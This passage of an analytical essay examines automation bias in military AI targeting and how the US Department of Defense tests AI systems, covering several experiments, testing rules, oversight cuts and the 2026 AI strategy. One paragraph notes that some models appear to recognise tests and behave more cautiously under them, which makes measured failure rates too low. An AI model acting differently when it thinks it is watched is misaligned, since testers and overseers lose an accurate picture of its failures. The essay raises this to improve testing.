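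The likely explanation is that the paper counts advice as followed only when someone changes an answer to match it. A cadet who correctly said "enemy", heard the AI agree and kept that answer would be counted as rejecting the AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, saying that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. The true rate of rejection must be well below 44%. The comparison with automation bias should be set aside until someone recounts only the rounds in which the AI and the participant disagreed.

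The paper also gives two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers. In its tables, the share of all rounds with advice, human or AI, in which the final answer differed from the first is 0.14 for cadets and 0.23 for the public. The text instead gives 0.065 and 0.116, which are about half as large. On either count, the cadets changed their answers roughly 60% as often as the public, so the comparison between the groups still holds, but the absolute rates in the text are best not used because the paper never defines them.

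### The effect of the words "extensive testing"

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing (0.085 against 0.046, on a scale the text doesn't define). The description made little difference to the matched public (0.117 against 0.114). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to the cadets.

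Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of calibrated trust, and that interpretation has some merit. An officer who hears that one system has finished its trials and another has not should treat the two differently. The cadets were not gullible either, since they changed their answers less often for a tested adviser than the public did for an untested one.

But the description carried no information about accuracy. The "extensively tested" advisers were right half the time, just like the others, so trusting them more could not have made the cadets' answers more accurate. The description also included no test results, and a system can be extensively tested and fail every test. The cadets had no error rate or test report, and did not know who had done the testing or in what conditions, beyond the phrase "these conditions".

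The result shows that future officers respond to a claim that testing took place, whereas calibrated trust would require them to respond to what the tests found. Relying on the claim is a good substitute for knowing the findings as long as people make such claims only about systems that did well. The experiment does not show whether cadets would notice a claim that did not deserve their trust, because it gave them no chance to do so.

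The rates also combine results for AI and human advisers, and for right and wrong advice, so it is unclear how much the description changed cadets' trust in AI specifically or whether it led them to make more errors. A better test would tell participants each system's actual error rate, say 5% for one and 40% for the other, and use the words "extensive testing" to describe the worse one.

Many of the young people in the matched sample may not have been paying much attention, since their practice scores were so close to guessing, and people who skim the pictures will probably also skim a line of text about the adviser. In the full sample of 9,000, describing the AI as tested did raise the rate of changed answers after AI advice by about 1.7 percentage points, so civilians do not ignore test claims altogether. The effect was stronger among people who already trusted AI more than average. Those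 who distrusted AI mostly continued to distrust it, whatever they read about its testing.

The cadets' overall score for trust in AI was almost the same as the matched public's, but the cadets were more doubtful about AI's accuracy. Among the public, people who agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets, those who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 6.9 points. So a claim that an AI system has been tested can influence people who have fairly sober views about AI.

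### Simulated drone strikes

Participants in the aircraft task only had to give a label. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked participants both to give a label and to decide whether to fire a missile.

In each of 12 rounds, the participant saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. A tick on a photograph meant enemies and a tilde meant civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its own answer, the participant answered again and decided whether to fire. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but it was not analysing the images. Its software made it disagree with the participant in half the rounds, whether or not the participant was right.

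To make participants take the decision seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. They also told participants in the instructions that surviving enemies would go on to kill civilians, so refusing to fire at anyone was not a safe choice.

In the first experiment, 135 undergraduates reversed their identification in 58.3% of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but after a disagreement their accuracy fell to 53.8%. In the second experiment, 423 American adults online reversed their identification in 67.3% of such rounds, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. After the robot disagreed, participants' final decision on whether to fire the missile contradicted their original identification in 61.9% of cases in the first experiment and 66.7% in the second.

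These rates are much higher than the 23% in the aircraft experiment, partly because Holbrook and colleagues counted only the rounds with a disagreement. In the aircraft task, the adviser would have agreed with the participant's first answer about half the time. Even if every change of answer there followed a disagreement, the rate would be at most about 46%, so the difference in counting doesn't explain the whole gap. In the drone task, participants relied on a fading memory of an image they could not look at again, whereas in the aircraft task they had reminders of features they could reason about.

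Uncertainty seems to explain much of why people deferred to the robot. In the first experiment, people who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their initial confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, against 49 for those who changed it. People who thought the robot was intelligent changed their answers more often. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85, even though they had been right about two-thirds of the time and the robot's answers were random.

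In principle, the participants could have noticed a problem with the robot from how often it disagreed with them. If a person is right with probability *p* and a machine with probability *q*, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*. Someone who is right 72% of the time, working with a machine that is right 90% of the time, should see about four disagreements in 12 rounds. The participants saw six. The difference hints that something was wrong, but it is too small to expect anyone to act on, especially as nobody learned which answers had been correct.

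The word "overtrust" is slightly harsh on the participants in the drone experiment. They did show automation bias, but an unsure person who accepts a second opinion from an apparently competent partner is not being foolish. Skitka's students had less excuse, because they had gauges on the screen that they knew to be accurate. The drone experiment is better evidence of how easily a machine can sway people who cannot check its answer than of how often people fail to check when they can.

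The study also offers evidence on whether a machine is more persuasive when it talks than when it displays a label. Some of the online participants worked with a humanlike robot or a talking machine, both of which responded to their choices in conversational phrases. Others had a machine that showed its identifications in a text box. The reversal rates were 67.9% with the robot, 68.9% with the talking machine and 65.1% with the text box, so conversation added perhaps three percentage points to an already very large effect. But the phrases were scripted and amounted to little more than "I don't agree". A language model can give reasons, which might persuade people more.

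Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task "bears no resemblance" to how militaries identify targets, and they call for studies of people with relevant expertise. A few researchers have since done such studies.

### What happens with military participants and harder choices

In a 2024 experiment, researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra showed people simulated battlefield scenes and asked them whether to shoot, with or without software that labelled what was on the screen. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues report in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* that the labels made no significant difference to these choices. The scenes were straightforward and participants felt sure of what they saw. This fits the drone experiments, since people who are confident in what they see have little reason to defer to a machine.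 The result offers limited reassurance, because armies buy such software mainly for scenes that are hard to interpret.

People's stated distrust of machines poorly predicts what they do. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets spend three months on command exercises, 41 with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. The cadets then faced a dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers (6 million deaths in total) to sacrificing all the civilians (4 million).

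After each cadet made a first choice, the assistant recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths. Thirty of the 62 cadets moved towards this recommendation. The assistant then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of those 30 moved again. The proportion who moved after the first recommendation was almost the same with the robot (49%) as with the human (48%), although several cadets with the robot wrote comments such as "I do not trust the morals of a computer".

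The dilemma had no correct answer, so none of this counts as a commission error. The experiment also lacked a group that answered three times without advice, and some cadets might have changed their minds simply from thinking again. Still, the results suggest that surveys should be read with caution. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which military respondents trusted AI in theory but held conservative views about how far to use it and how closely to supervise it. Such views might not hold once respondents receive an actual recommendation.

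*Black Box Warfare* (2026) provides the strongest evidence against a general tendency to over-trust machines. Researchers built a close replica of a real decision-support system for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion instead of automation bias, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's recommendation reduced the aversion.

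This sample is more than eight times the size of the one at West Point, and the participants and software are much closer to those in real military use, so the results deserve more weight than those from experiments on undergraduates. According to a reader's summary posted under Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the experiments also compared recommendations from AI with those from human analysts. Participants preferred the human analysts, but less so when they could see the source data behind the AI's advice. The same summary reports that personal traits also mattered, and that participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes.

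The Israeli result has two limits. First, preferring a human analyst is a mistake only if the AI is more reliable, and an officer who hesitates over a strike that would kill many civilians may be doing the job properly. For the same reason, less aversion to AI is not always an improvement. An explanation can make people accept bad advice as well as good, and Kahn and colleagues note that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. Second, participants knew researchers were watching, and people probably take more care over a handful of test cases than over the hundredth recommendation of a wartime shift.

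The Israeli and American findings may also be less opposed than they look. Holbrook's participants were more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian" when the robot disagreed than the reverse, so they too resisted advice that favoured killing. Even so, they followed the robot's random advice in most of the rounds in which it disagreed with them. Someone could readily accept a machine's claim about what a picture shows and still resist its recommendation to bomb the target. If so, people would resist a targeting system least at the early stage, when an analyst decides what an object is, and an officer who later hesitated over the strike would be relying on an identification that nobody had properly checked.

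## How the US military tests AI systems and what the tests miss

The West Point cadets trusted an adviser more when they read that it had undergone extensive testing. In real military use, such a claim justifies trust only if the testers tried the system on the right cases, with the right people, and recorded what went wrong. The United States is a good place to check this because the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, publishes many of its testing rules, and congressional auditors report on how the rules work in practice.

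### From the developer's images to a unit in the field

The launcher detector that mislabelled the truck carrying irrigation pipe was trained on thousands of labelled images. Its developers adjusted the model until its answers matched the labels, and nobody wrote rules telling it what a launcher looks like. Such a model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and most of them mean nothing to a person who reads them.

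In developmental testing, engineers first test the model on labelled images that they kept out of its training data. They count false alarms and misses separately, because a detector that finds every launcher is useless if it also flags every truck. They then connect the model to the camera and data link and measure both again.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises government teams on developmental testing, describes traditional comprehensive testing as "no longer feasible" for many AI components. A small change in the input can change a model's answer, the answers depend in complex ways on the training data, and developers keep altering the system. Test teams therefore struggle to generalise from the cases they tested to other cases.

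One remedy in the guidebook is to bring testers in early so that they can ask for testable requirements, such as "misses no more than 5% of launchers at night" rather than "identifies launchers reliably." Another is to use formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about what software can do. A proof might establish that the software never passes on a target without an analyst's approval, but it can't establish that a truck is a launcher, because nobody can define mathematically what a launcher looks like.

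The guidebook also lists calibrated trust as something to test during development, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) issued guidance in 2024 on testing people and AI together. For the detector, testers would give analysts some labels known to be wrong and count how many the analysts catch, a check that nobody made on Patriot.

The armed services then run operational tests, in which ordinary analysts use the system in realistic conditions. For the largest weapon programmes, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) approves the test plan beforehand and evaluates the results. Congress created the director's office in 1983, after scandals over the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress, so a service eager to buy a weapon does not make the final judgment on how well it works.

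Once a unit has the detector, the service should keep collecting data on it and test later changes, because a good result from March is weak evidence of how well a version the developer retrained in June will work.

### Which rules bind and which only advise

The main binding rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that a person has selected. Whichever purchasing process the department uses, both kinds must undergo realistic developmental and operational testing, including checks for unexpected behaviour. Operators must get clear feedback on the system's status, which the Gettysburg's crew did not have when their IFF failed. The directive lists "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of failure, so a test that ignores automation bias is incomplete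 by the department's own standard.

Three senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and similar threats, a description that fits Patriot's automatic mode and Aegis. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover testing duties. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a loophole and cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review.

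The directive's coverage of an AI tool depends more on where the tool runs than on what it does. The directive applies only to weapon systems, and it uses a Pentagon dictionary's definition of that term.

| | Detector built into an armed drone | Same detector in separate analysis software | Chatbot that summarises intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing duties in Directive 3000.09 | Yes | Arguable | No |
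| Senior review | No, if a person selects each target | No | No |
| 2025 guidebook (advice only) | Yes | Yes | Mostly left to later editions |

Inside the drone, the detector is part of a semi-autonomous weapon, because the definition includes weapons that cue possible targets to an operator. The same model on an analyst's computer might send the same target to the same drone, yet its developer could argue that it is only an information tool. The chatbot falls outside the directive even if an officer asks it which target to strike first. (The terms are in dispute more widely. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.)

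President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), has a wider scope, covering all AI that national security agencies adopt, including chatbots. It requires this AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and requires agencies to test it. It defines reliability as performing without failure under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance in varied conditions, including ones outside the intended range. It also gave the department until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09, so the 2023 wording may no longer be current.

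Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, object that the memorandum named no office to take charge of assurance and provided no money for it. The first objection is a little too strong, because the memorandum required the department, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard test methods within 120 days. But it did not settle who would run the tests or how many failures would be acceptable.

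### Why frontier models strain the process

Kane and Chaudhry point out that older military AI did one task and stayed the same after delivery, which testers could plan around. A general-purpose model does many tasks and keeps changing. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform is meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to such models. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office, records that the department had counted 378 uses of AI by February. A list like that is a reasonable guide for testing detectors, but chatbot users can quickly invent uses that it doesn't include.

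Kane and Chaudhry cite an April 2025 benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Those rates are too old to show how often a model on a military network is wrong today.

The models also change faster than the test process was designed to handle. In August 2026, a Pentagon official said the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*. Since May, eight companies have had clearance to supply frontier models to the most highly classified networks, up from one.

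When a system changes, Directive 3000.09 has testers examine each new or revised "operating state". This suits a weapon such as Patriot, whose modes the testers can list. If the manufacturer alters standby mode, they can concentrate on that mode and the ways in and out of it. But when a supplier replaces a language model, any answer may change. The new model may well be better on average and still fail at a task the old one handled, and nobody knows in advance which task to retest.

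Scoring is harder too. A blank radar screen is an obvious failure, but when a model's fluent summary of a 40-page report omits the one sentence that mattered, nobody can tell without reading the report. Fluent prose can therefore mislead the people scoring the test as well as the operators, especially if the scorers have a deadline.

Finally, some models show signs of recognising when they are being tested. Test questions tend to be tidier than real ones, with invented place names and no history of earlier messages. If a model behaves more cautiously when it notices these cues, testers will measure a failure rate that is too low. Running more trials of the same kind won't help, because every trial has the same bias. The Navy had a similar problem when it tested Aegis at sea, because the crews knew roughly what was coming.

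Recognising a test could affect whether a model reports that it lacks information or stays within its instructions, but it does not help the model identify whether a blurred shape is a launcher. Testers can reduce the problem by building cases from real records and by comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in daily use.

### How many trials it takes to rule out a rare failure

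Even with a fixed system and honest answers, rare failures take a great many trials to rule out. Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a single failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, testers find the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean trials.

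A hundred trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would still have been troublesome for Patriot crews in 2003, and ruling it out would take 30,000.

Good systems can also fail this test. A detector that fails once in 2,000 trials, half the permitted rate of 1 in 1,000, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. If it fails once, the testers need roughly 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim. A programme manager who has the budget for only 3,000 will be tempted to explain the failure away.

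Software tested on its own can get through 3,000 trials quickly when each trial is an image. But the formula assumes that the trials are independent and represent real use, and 3,000 frames from one flight over one valley are nearly the same trial repeated. Someone also has to know what was in each image, and the enemy may change its decoys after the test.

Trials with people take longer. If an analyst needs two minutes for each image, 3,000 trials take 100 hours, which a serious programme can manage. If each trial is an hour of planning with a chatbot, 3,000 trials take 3,000 hours. Finishing within 30 days would require 100 sessions a day, and testers would have to start again whenever a new model changed the answers.

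Testers can save much of this effort by planting errors. Suppose 300 trials without an error show that the software is wrong less than 1% of the time, and analysts then catch all of 60 planted errors, which puts their miss rate below about 5%. Multiplying the two rates gives fewer than one uncaught error in 2,000 cases, with at least 90% confidence. Testers who looked only at finished decisions would need thousands of error-free trials to reach the same conclusion.

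But the multiplication is valid only if people catch the software's real errors as often as they catch planted ones. Software often fails on images that are hard for people too. Analysts who know a test includes planted errors will also look harder than on an ordinary night.

### Fewer people to check the results

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described weaknesses in the department's AI testing in *Safe and Effective* (2025). Testers may not know that a system contains AI, because contracts do not always require the supplier to disclose it. Programmes build their own simulation tools instead of sharing validated ones. The department has ethical principles for AI, but testers lack measurable versions of them, so they would struggle to fail a targeting aid for not being "equitable" enough. CNAS also wants testers and operators involved earlier, a step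 that Patriot's developers neglected decades ago.

In December 2025, GAO made similar criticisms of weapons testing in general. It made 13 recommendations, including involving testers earlier and getting continuing input from users. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026, the department had not acted on any of them, according to a letter from members of Congress that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published.

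In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shrank DOT&E, the office that gives an independent opinion, limiting it to 30 civilian posts. His order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cited an internal review that found redundant and non-essential functions were slowing the delivery of weapons.

The size of the cut depends on which starting figure is used. The letter from Congress cites GAO's briefing slides for a figure of 126 authorised civilian posts before the order. A table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 for May 2025. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) gives 94 employees, with 15 service members to remain alongside the 30 civilians. GAO's table shows a partial recovery to 45 civilian posts by January 2026, which the letter does not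 mention. The office therefore has about a third to half of its former civilian posts. The recovery was uneven. The group for space and strategic weapons fell from 14 posts to three and then rose to nine, while the group for land warfare fell from 19 to four and then rose to five.

The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, though GAO attributes this to several factors. Remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. For about two months they had no access to the central store of test data, because the order had ended the contract of the institute that managed it. Crews can allow for a weapon's documented shortfalls, but GAO concluded that the cuts made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

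Some former officials were less alarmed, telling Defense One that the cuts might lower the quality of the office's second opinions without affecting safety. GAO accepts that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. DOT&E existed throughout the 1990s and did not get Patriot's misclassification problem fixed, so a larger office would guarantee little if nobody had to act on its findings. But the cuts mean it will find fewer problems, and there is no sign that the services have become better at acting on those it reports.

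Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) explains that the office's formal mandate does not cover the "middle tier" of acquisition, a quick route for prototypes and rapid fielding. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such projects, and GAO was concerned that services might be choosing this route to avoid operational tests. By the end of July the department had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. Those reports were the easiest way for outsiders, including allied forces that buy the same weapons, to learn what the tests had found.

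Most of these figures cover all kinds of weapons. A chatbot or a stand-alone targeting aid may never have been on the oversight list. The services and CDAO are largely responsible for such tools, and CDAO has few staff for the work. The office that the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

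CDAO has also lost some independence. It used to report to the Deputy Secretary, but in August 2025 the department moved it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. That official already oversaw developmental testing, and since January 2026 has also been in charge of removing whatever slows AI down.

### The January 2026 strategy

That second job comes from the AI strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). The strategy requires CDAO to arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes the ability to do so a primary criterion for future purchases. It also lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with rules on contracting and data sharing. Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air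 University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. It therefore cannot waive Congress's rules for major weapon programmes. Directive 3000.09 is the department's own policy, so on a plain reading the board could waive it, including the testing duties that the directive's own waiver clause does not cover. The strategy does not mention the directive.

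The strategy's measures of success are how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it, how it affects missions and how "objective" the models are. None of these is an error rate, although officials could count errors under mission effects. Kane and Chaudhry, who think many of the old barriers should have been removed, report that the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations and said nothing about their status.

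A 30-day limit leaves enough time to run a new model through an existing large automated test and have analysts try it on their most important tasks, but not to design such a test, find representative cases and recruit the analysts. How much testing the department can do in that time will depend on what it has prepared beforehand, and the offices that would do this preparation are short of staff.

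### The dispute with Anthropic

The strategy also required contracts to allow "any lawful use" of a model. This conflicted with the terms sought by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and was then the only frontier supplier on the most classified networks. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Hegseth that the company wanted assurances that its models would not be used for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Anthropic wanted the second limit partly because it did not consider current models reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person.

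Hegseth replied that Raytheon does not dictate how the military uses its missiles. That is a reasonable position on who should decide, but it doesn't address whether the product is good enough for the job. The military can judge that for missiles because it tests a fixed design against a specification before relying on it. Supporting a claim that an AI model would choose a wrong target less than once in 1,000 times would require about 3,000 error-free, representative trials of that particular model. A company's doubts about its own product are weaker evidence than such a test, but they are a good reason to run one.

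When Amodei refused to give way, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and banned its products from military use. By August 2026, officials said close to 100% of the military systems that had used Claude, including the Maven targeting system, had switched to other frontier models. But the Air Force, after telling contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September, told them to stand by while litigation continued, and the NSA was still using the company's Mythos model experimentally.

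Whichever side was right, the switch meant that an analyst who had learned over several months where Claude tended to go wrong had to start again with a model that goes wrong in different places. The department also had to redo any tests it had run on Claude.

### The case for fielding fast and learning in use

The Pentagon argues that delay also harms people. Hegseth wrote in the strategy that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than using imperfectly aligned models, which do not always behave as intended. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Barrier Removal Board, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era," according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

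The strongest part of this case is that a new model usually replaces an older model or an unaided person, and those make mistakes too. Suppose the launcher detector is right 94% of the time, its successor is right 97% of the time, and analysts need 1,000 images labeled a day. Delaying the successor by 30 days would then mean 900 extra wrong labels. Testing each version on about 750 images would usually reveal that three-point gap, while ruling out a rare disaster takes far more images. A department in a hurry could reasonably run the short comparison first and restrict the new model to less dangerous work until the longer test is done.

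Patriot's history also supports the argument, because the software fix that would have helped the battery at Dhahran already existed but arrived too late. Slow testing also doesn't always give a better answer, because enemies adapt. A careful two-year trial against decoys from last year may be less useful than a rough trial against the ones the enemy is using now.

Learning in use could also supply representative cases, which are the hardest thing to get in a laboratory. The strategy calls for putting AI in operators' hands and gathering their feedback "within days not years". A busy unit could give the detector 3,000 real trials in three days.

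Using an AI system in operations provides trials of it but doesn't show whether its answers were right. Somebody still has to find out whether a truck that the software identified as a launcher was one, and after a strike the wreck may lie in enemy territory. If the software misses a launcher, there is no record of the mistake until the launcher fires. Learning in use therefore works best where mistakes are discovered quickly and do little harm, as when a model drafts a supply request or writes code that either runs or doesn't, and worst for choosing targets.

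Kane and Chaudhry add that haste can defeat its own purpose, since operators tend to bypass a system when nobody has worked out how it fails. Overreliance would be harder to spot, because the strategy ties future funding mainly to usage and mission effects, and usage rises just as much when analysts have stopped checking a model as when they have good reason to rely on it.

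## Why over-trust and weak testing make each other worse

Analysts who stop checking a model's answers also stop finding its mistakes. If nobody measured the error rate before the model entered service, finding mistakes in use was the unit's best chance of learning it. Weak testing therefore leaves analysts unsure how far to trust the model, and those who trust it too much miss the evidence they need to decide.

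### Relying on a system whose error rate nobody knows

Users can learn how often a system is wrong from earlier tests or from feedback on its answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined what people do with and without feedback. In its third experiment, 420 undergraduates answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then revisited five of them with advice from a language model. Some students talked with the model, while others saw only a one-line hint. On the first four of these questions, the model was either right every time or wrong every time. The fifth was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always argued for a wrong answer.

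Among students who talked with the model and learned the correct answer after each question, 67% gave in on the fifth question if the model had been right on the first four, and 21% if it had been wrong on all four. Students who got no feedback were no more cautious after four wrong answers. Of these students, 48% gave in after four wrong answers and 38% after four right ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

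Students who conversed with the model gave in 42% of the time overall, compared with 17% for those who saw only the hint. This is fairly direct evidence that a language model's arguments can mislead people more than a bare label on a screen. However, the researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible, and no targeting display is given that instruction.

Giving people an accurate error rate seems to help. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), people judged faces better when they knew the AI's accuracy than when they had to work it out by watching. A false figure only partly misled them. They agreed with a 60% accurate model slightly more often when told it was 90% accurate, but they agreed more with a model that really was 90% accurate, even when told it was only 60% accurate. People can judge a face for themselves, which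 gives them some idea of whether the AI is any good, but an analyst looking at a blurred shape under a tarpaulin is less able to check the AI this way.

Explanations from the AI may be a poor substitute for feedback on outcomes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of 74 studies, found that people working with AI tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone when they received both explanations and feedback. When they received explanations without feedback, they tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. The studies differed in many other ways, so this result is tentative.

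### Testing the model together with its user

A commander cannot predict the number of wrong decisions from the software's error rate alone, even if that rate is well measured. Suppose a model is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, but its mistakes are so odd that analysts catch 40 of them. Its replacement is wrong in 30 cases, but its mistakes are plausible and analysts catch nine. The replacement would do better in a test of the software alone, although analysts would act on 21 wrong recommendations instead of 10.

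Experiments in many fields have found that a person and an AI together often do worse than one of them would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 studies. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better at the task than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, presumably because people overrode some of its good answers. An October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis*, again found that combinations did worse on average than the better of the two, by about a third of a standard deviation.

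Adding a human reviewer can therefore make an accurate system less accurate, or barely improve an inaccurate one. Only testing the reviewer and the system together can show which of these happens.

### How each check becomes an excuse to skimp on the other

A programme manager who is short of time can argue that a targeting aid needs less testing because an analyst will approve every target. That is reasonable if the analyst catches most of the aid's mistakes. But the analyst may approve targets quickly because she assumes the military would not have issued a badly tested system. She and the manager are then each relying on the other to catch the mistakes.

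The Patriot missile system followed this pattern. Testers assumed that crews would catch the software's misclassifications, while the Army trained the crews to trust the software. Directive 3000.09 contains a milder version of the pattern. It exempts weapons from senior review if a person selects the targets, though it still requires testing.

A medical experiment shows that telling people to check software's advice may achieve little. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe drugs for invented patients. They told the students that initial testing had shown the software's alerts to be "highly accurate", but that the alerts had occasionally been wrong, so the students should always double-check them in an on-screen drug reference.

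When the software wrongly warned against a safe drug, the students left that drug out in 64% of cases, compared with 7% when they had no software. When it failed to warn of a dangerous prescription, they missed the danger in 78% of cases, compared with 49% without software. Every student heard the same introduction, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the claim about testing. The results do show that people may still check much less than a manager would count on, even after hearing such a claim together with an explicit instruction to verify.

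A reviewer can also appear to check thoroughly and still miss things. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half checked boards that a robot had supposedly inspected first. The robot marked every defect in the first three rounds and missed five in the fourth. On average, students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five, while students working alone found 4.2. Both groups looked at almost all of each board and took their time. An audit of only which images a reviewer opened, and for how long, would not have revealed the problem.

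### A worked example

The number of wrong recommendations that people act on is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *d*)

where *N* is the number of recommendations, *e* is the share that are wrong, and *d* is the share of the wrong ones that the operator catches. The result counts commission errors and leaves out omission errors.

Suppose that a unit receives 1,000 recommendations. The figures below are invented.

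| Share wrong (*e*) | Share of those caught (*d*) | Wrong recommendations caught | Wrong recommendations acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| 15% | 80% | 120 | 30 |
| 5% | 30% | 15 | 35 |
| 15% | 30% | 45 | 105 |

Weak testing raises *e* indirectly, by leaving faults unrepaired and letting commanders use the software in conditions where it performs badly. Tripling *e* alone adds 20 to the original 10 wrong recommendations that a unit acts on, and cutting *d* to 30% alone adds 25. A unit with both problems acts on 105 wrong recommendations, rather than the 55 expected if the two effects simply added up, because careless checking lets through most of the extra mistakes as well as most of the original ones.

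The number of errors caught may be more worrying, because it is the only number the unit sees. Analysts reject 40 wrong recommendations in the best case and 45 in the worst, so a commander who tracked rejections would see almost no difference between a unit acting on 10 errors and one acting on 105. If the software stayed the same and the analysts became less careful, rejections would fall from 40 to 15, and the commander might conclude that the software had improved and needed less testing.

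Testers can avoid this problem by measuring *d* separately. If analysts catch 30% of the errors that testers plant and reject 45 genuine errors, the software has probably made about 45 ÷ 0.3 = 150 genuine errors, an error rate of 15%.

### How accuracy affects checking

The table treats *e* and *d* as independent, but in practice people check less when a system seems dependable. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies of people using automation. Kahn and colleagues quote its finding that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with "constantly highly accurate" automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

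That comparison mixes high accuracy with constant accuracy. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. For some, the system's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, and for others it switched between the two every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were much worse at noticing when the automation failed. So predictability may make people less watchful even when a system is not very reliable. Accuracy also seems to matter. In an experiment described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the work by hand.

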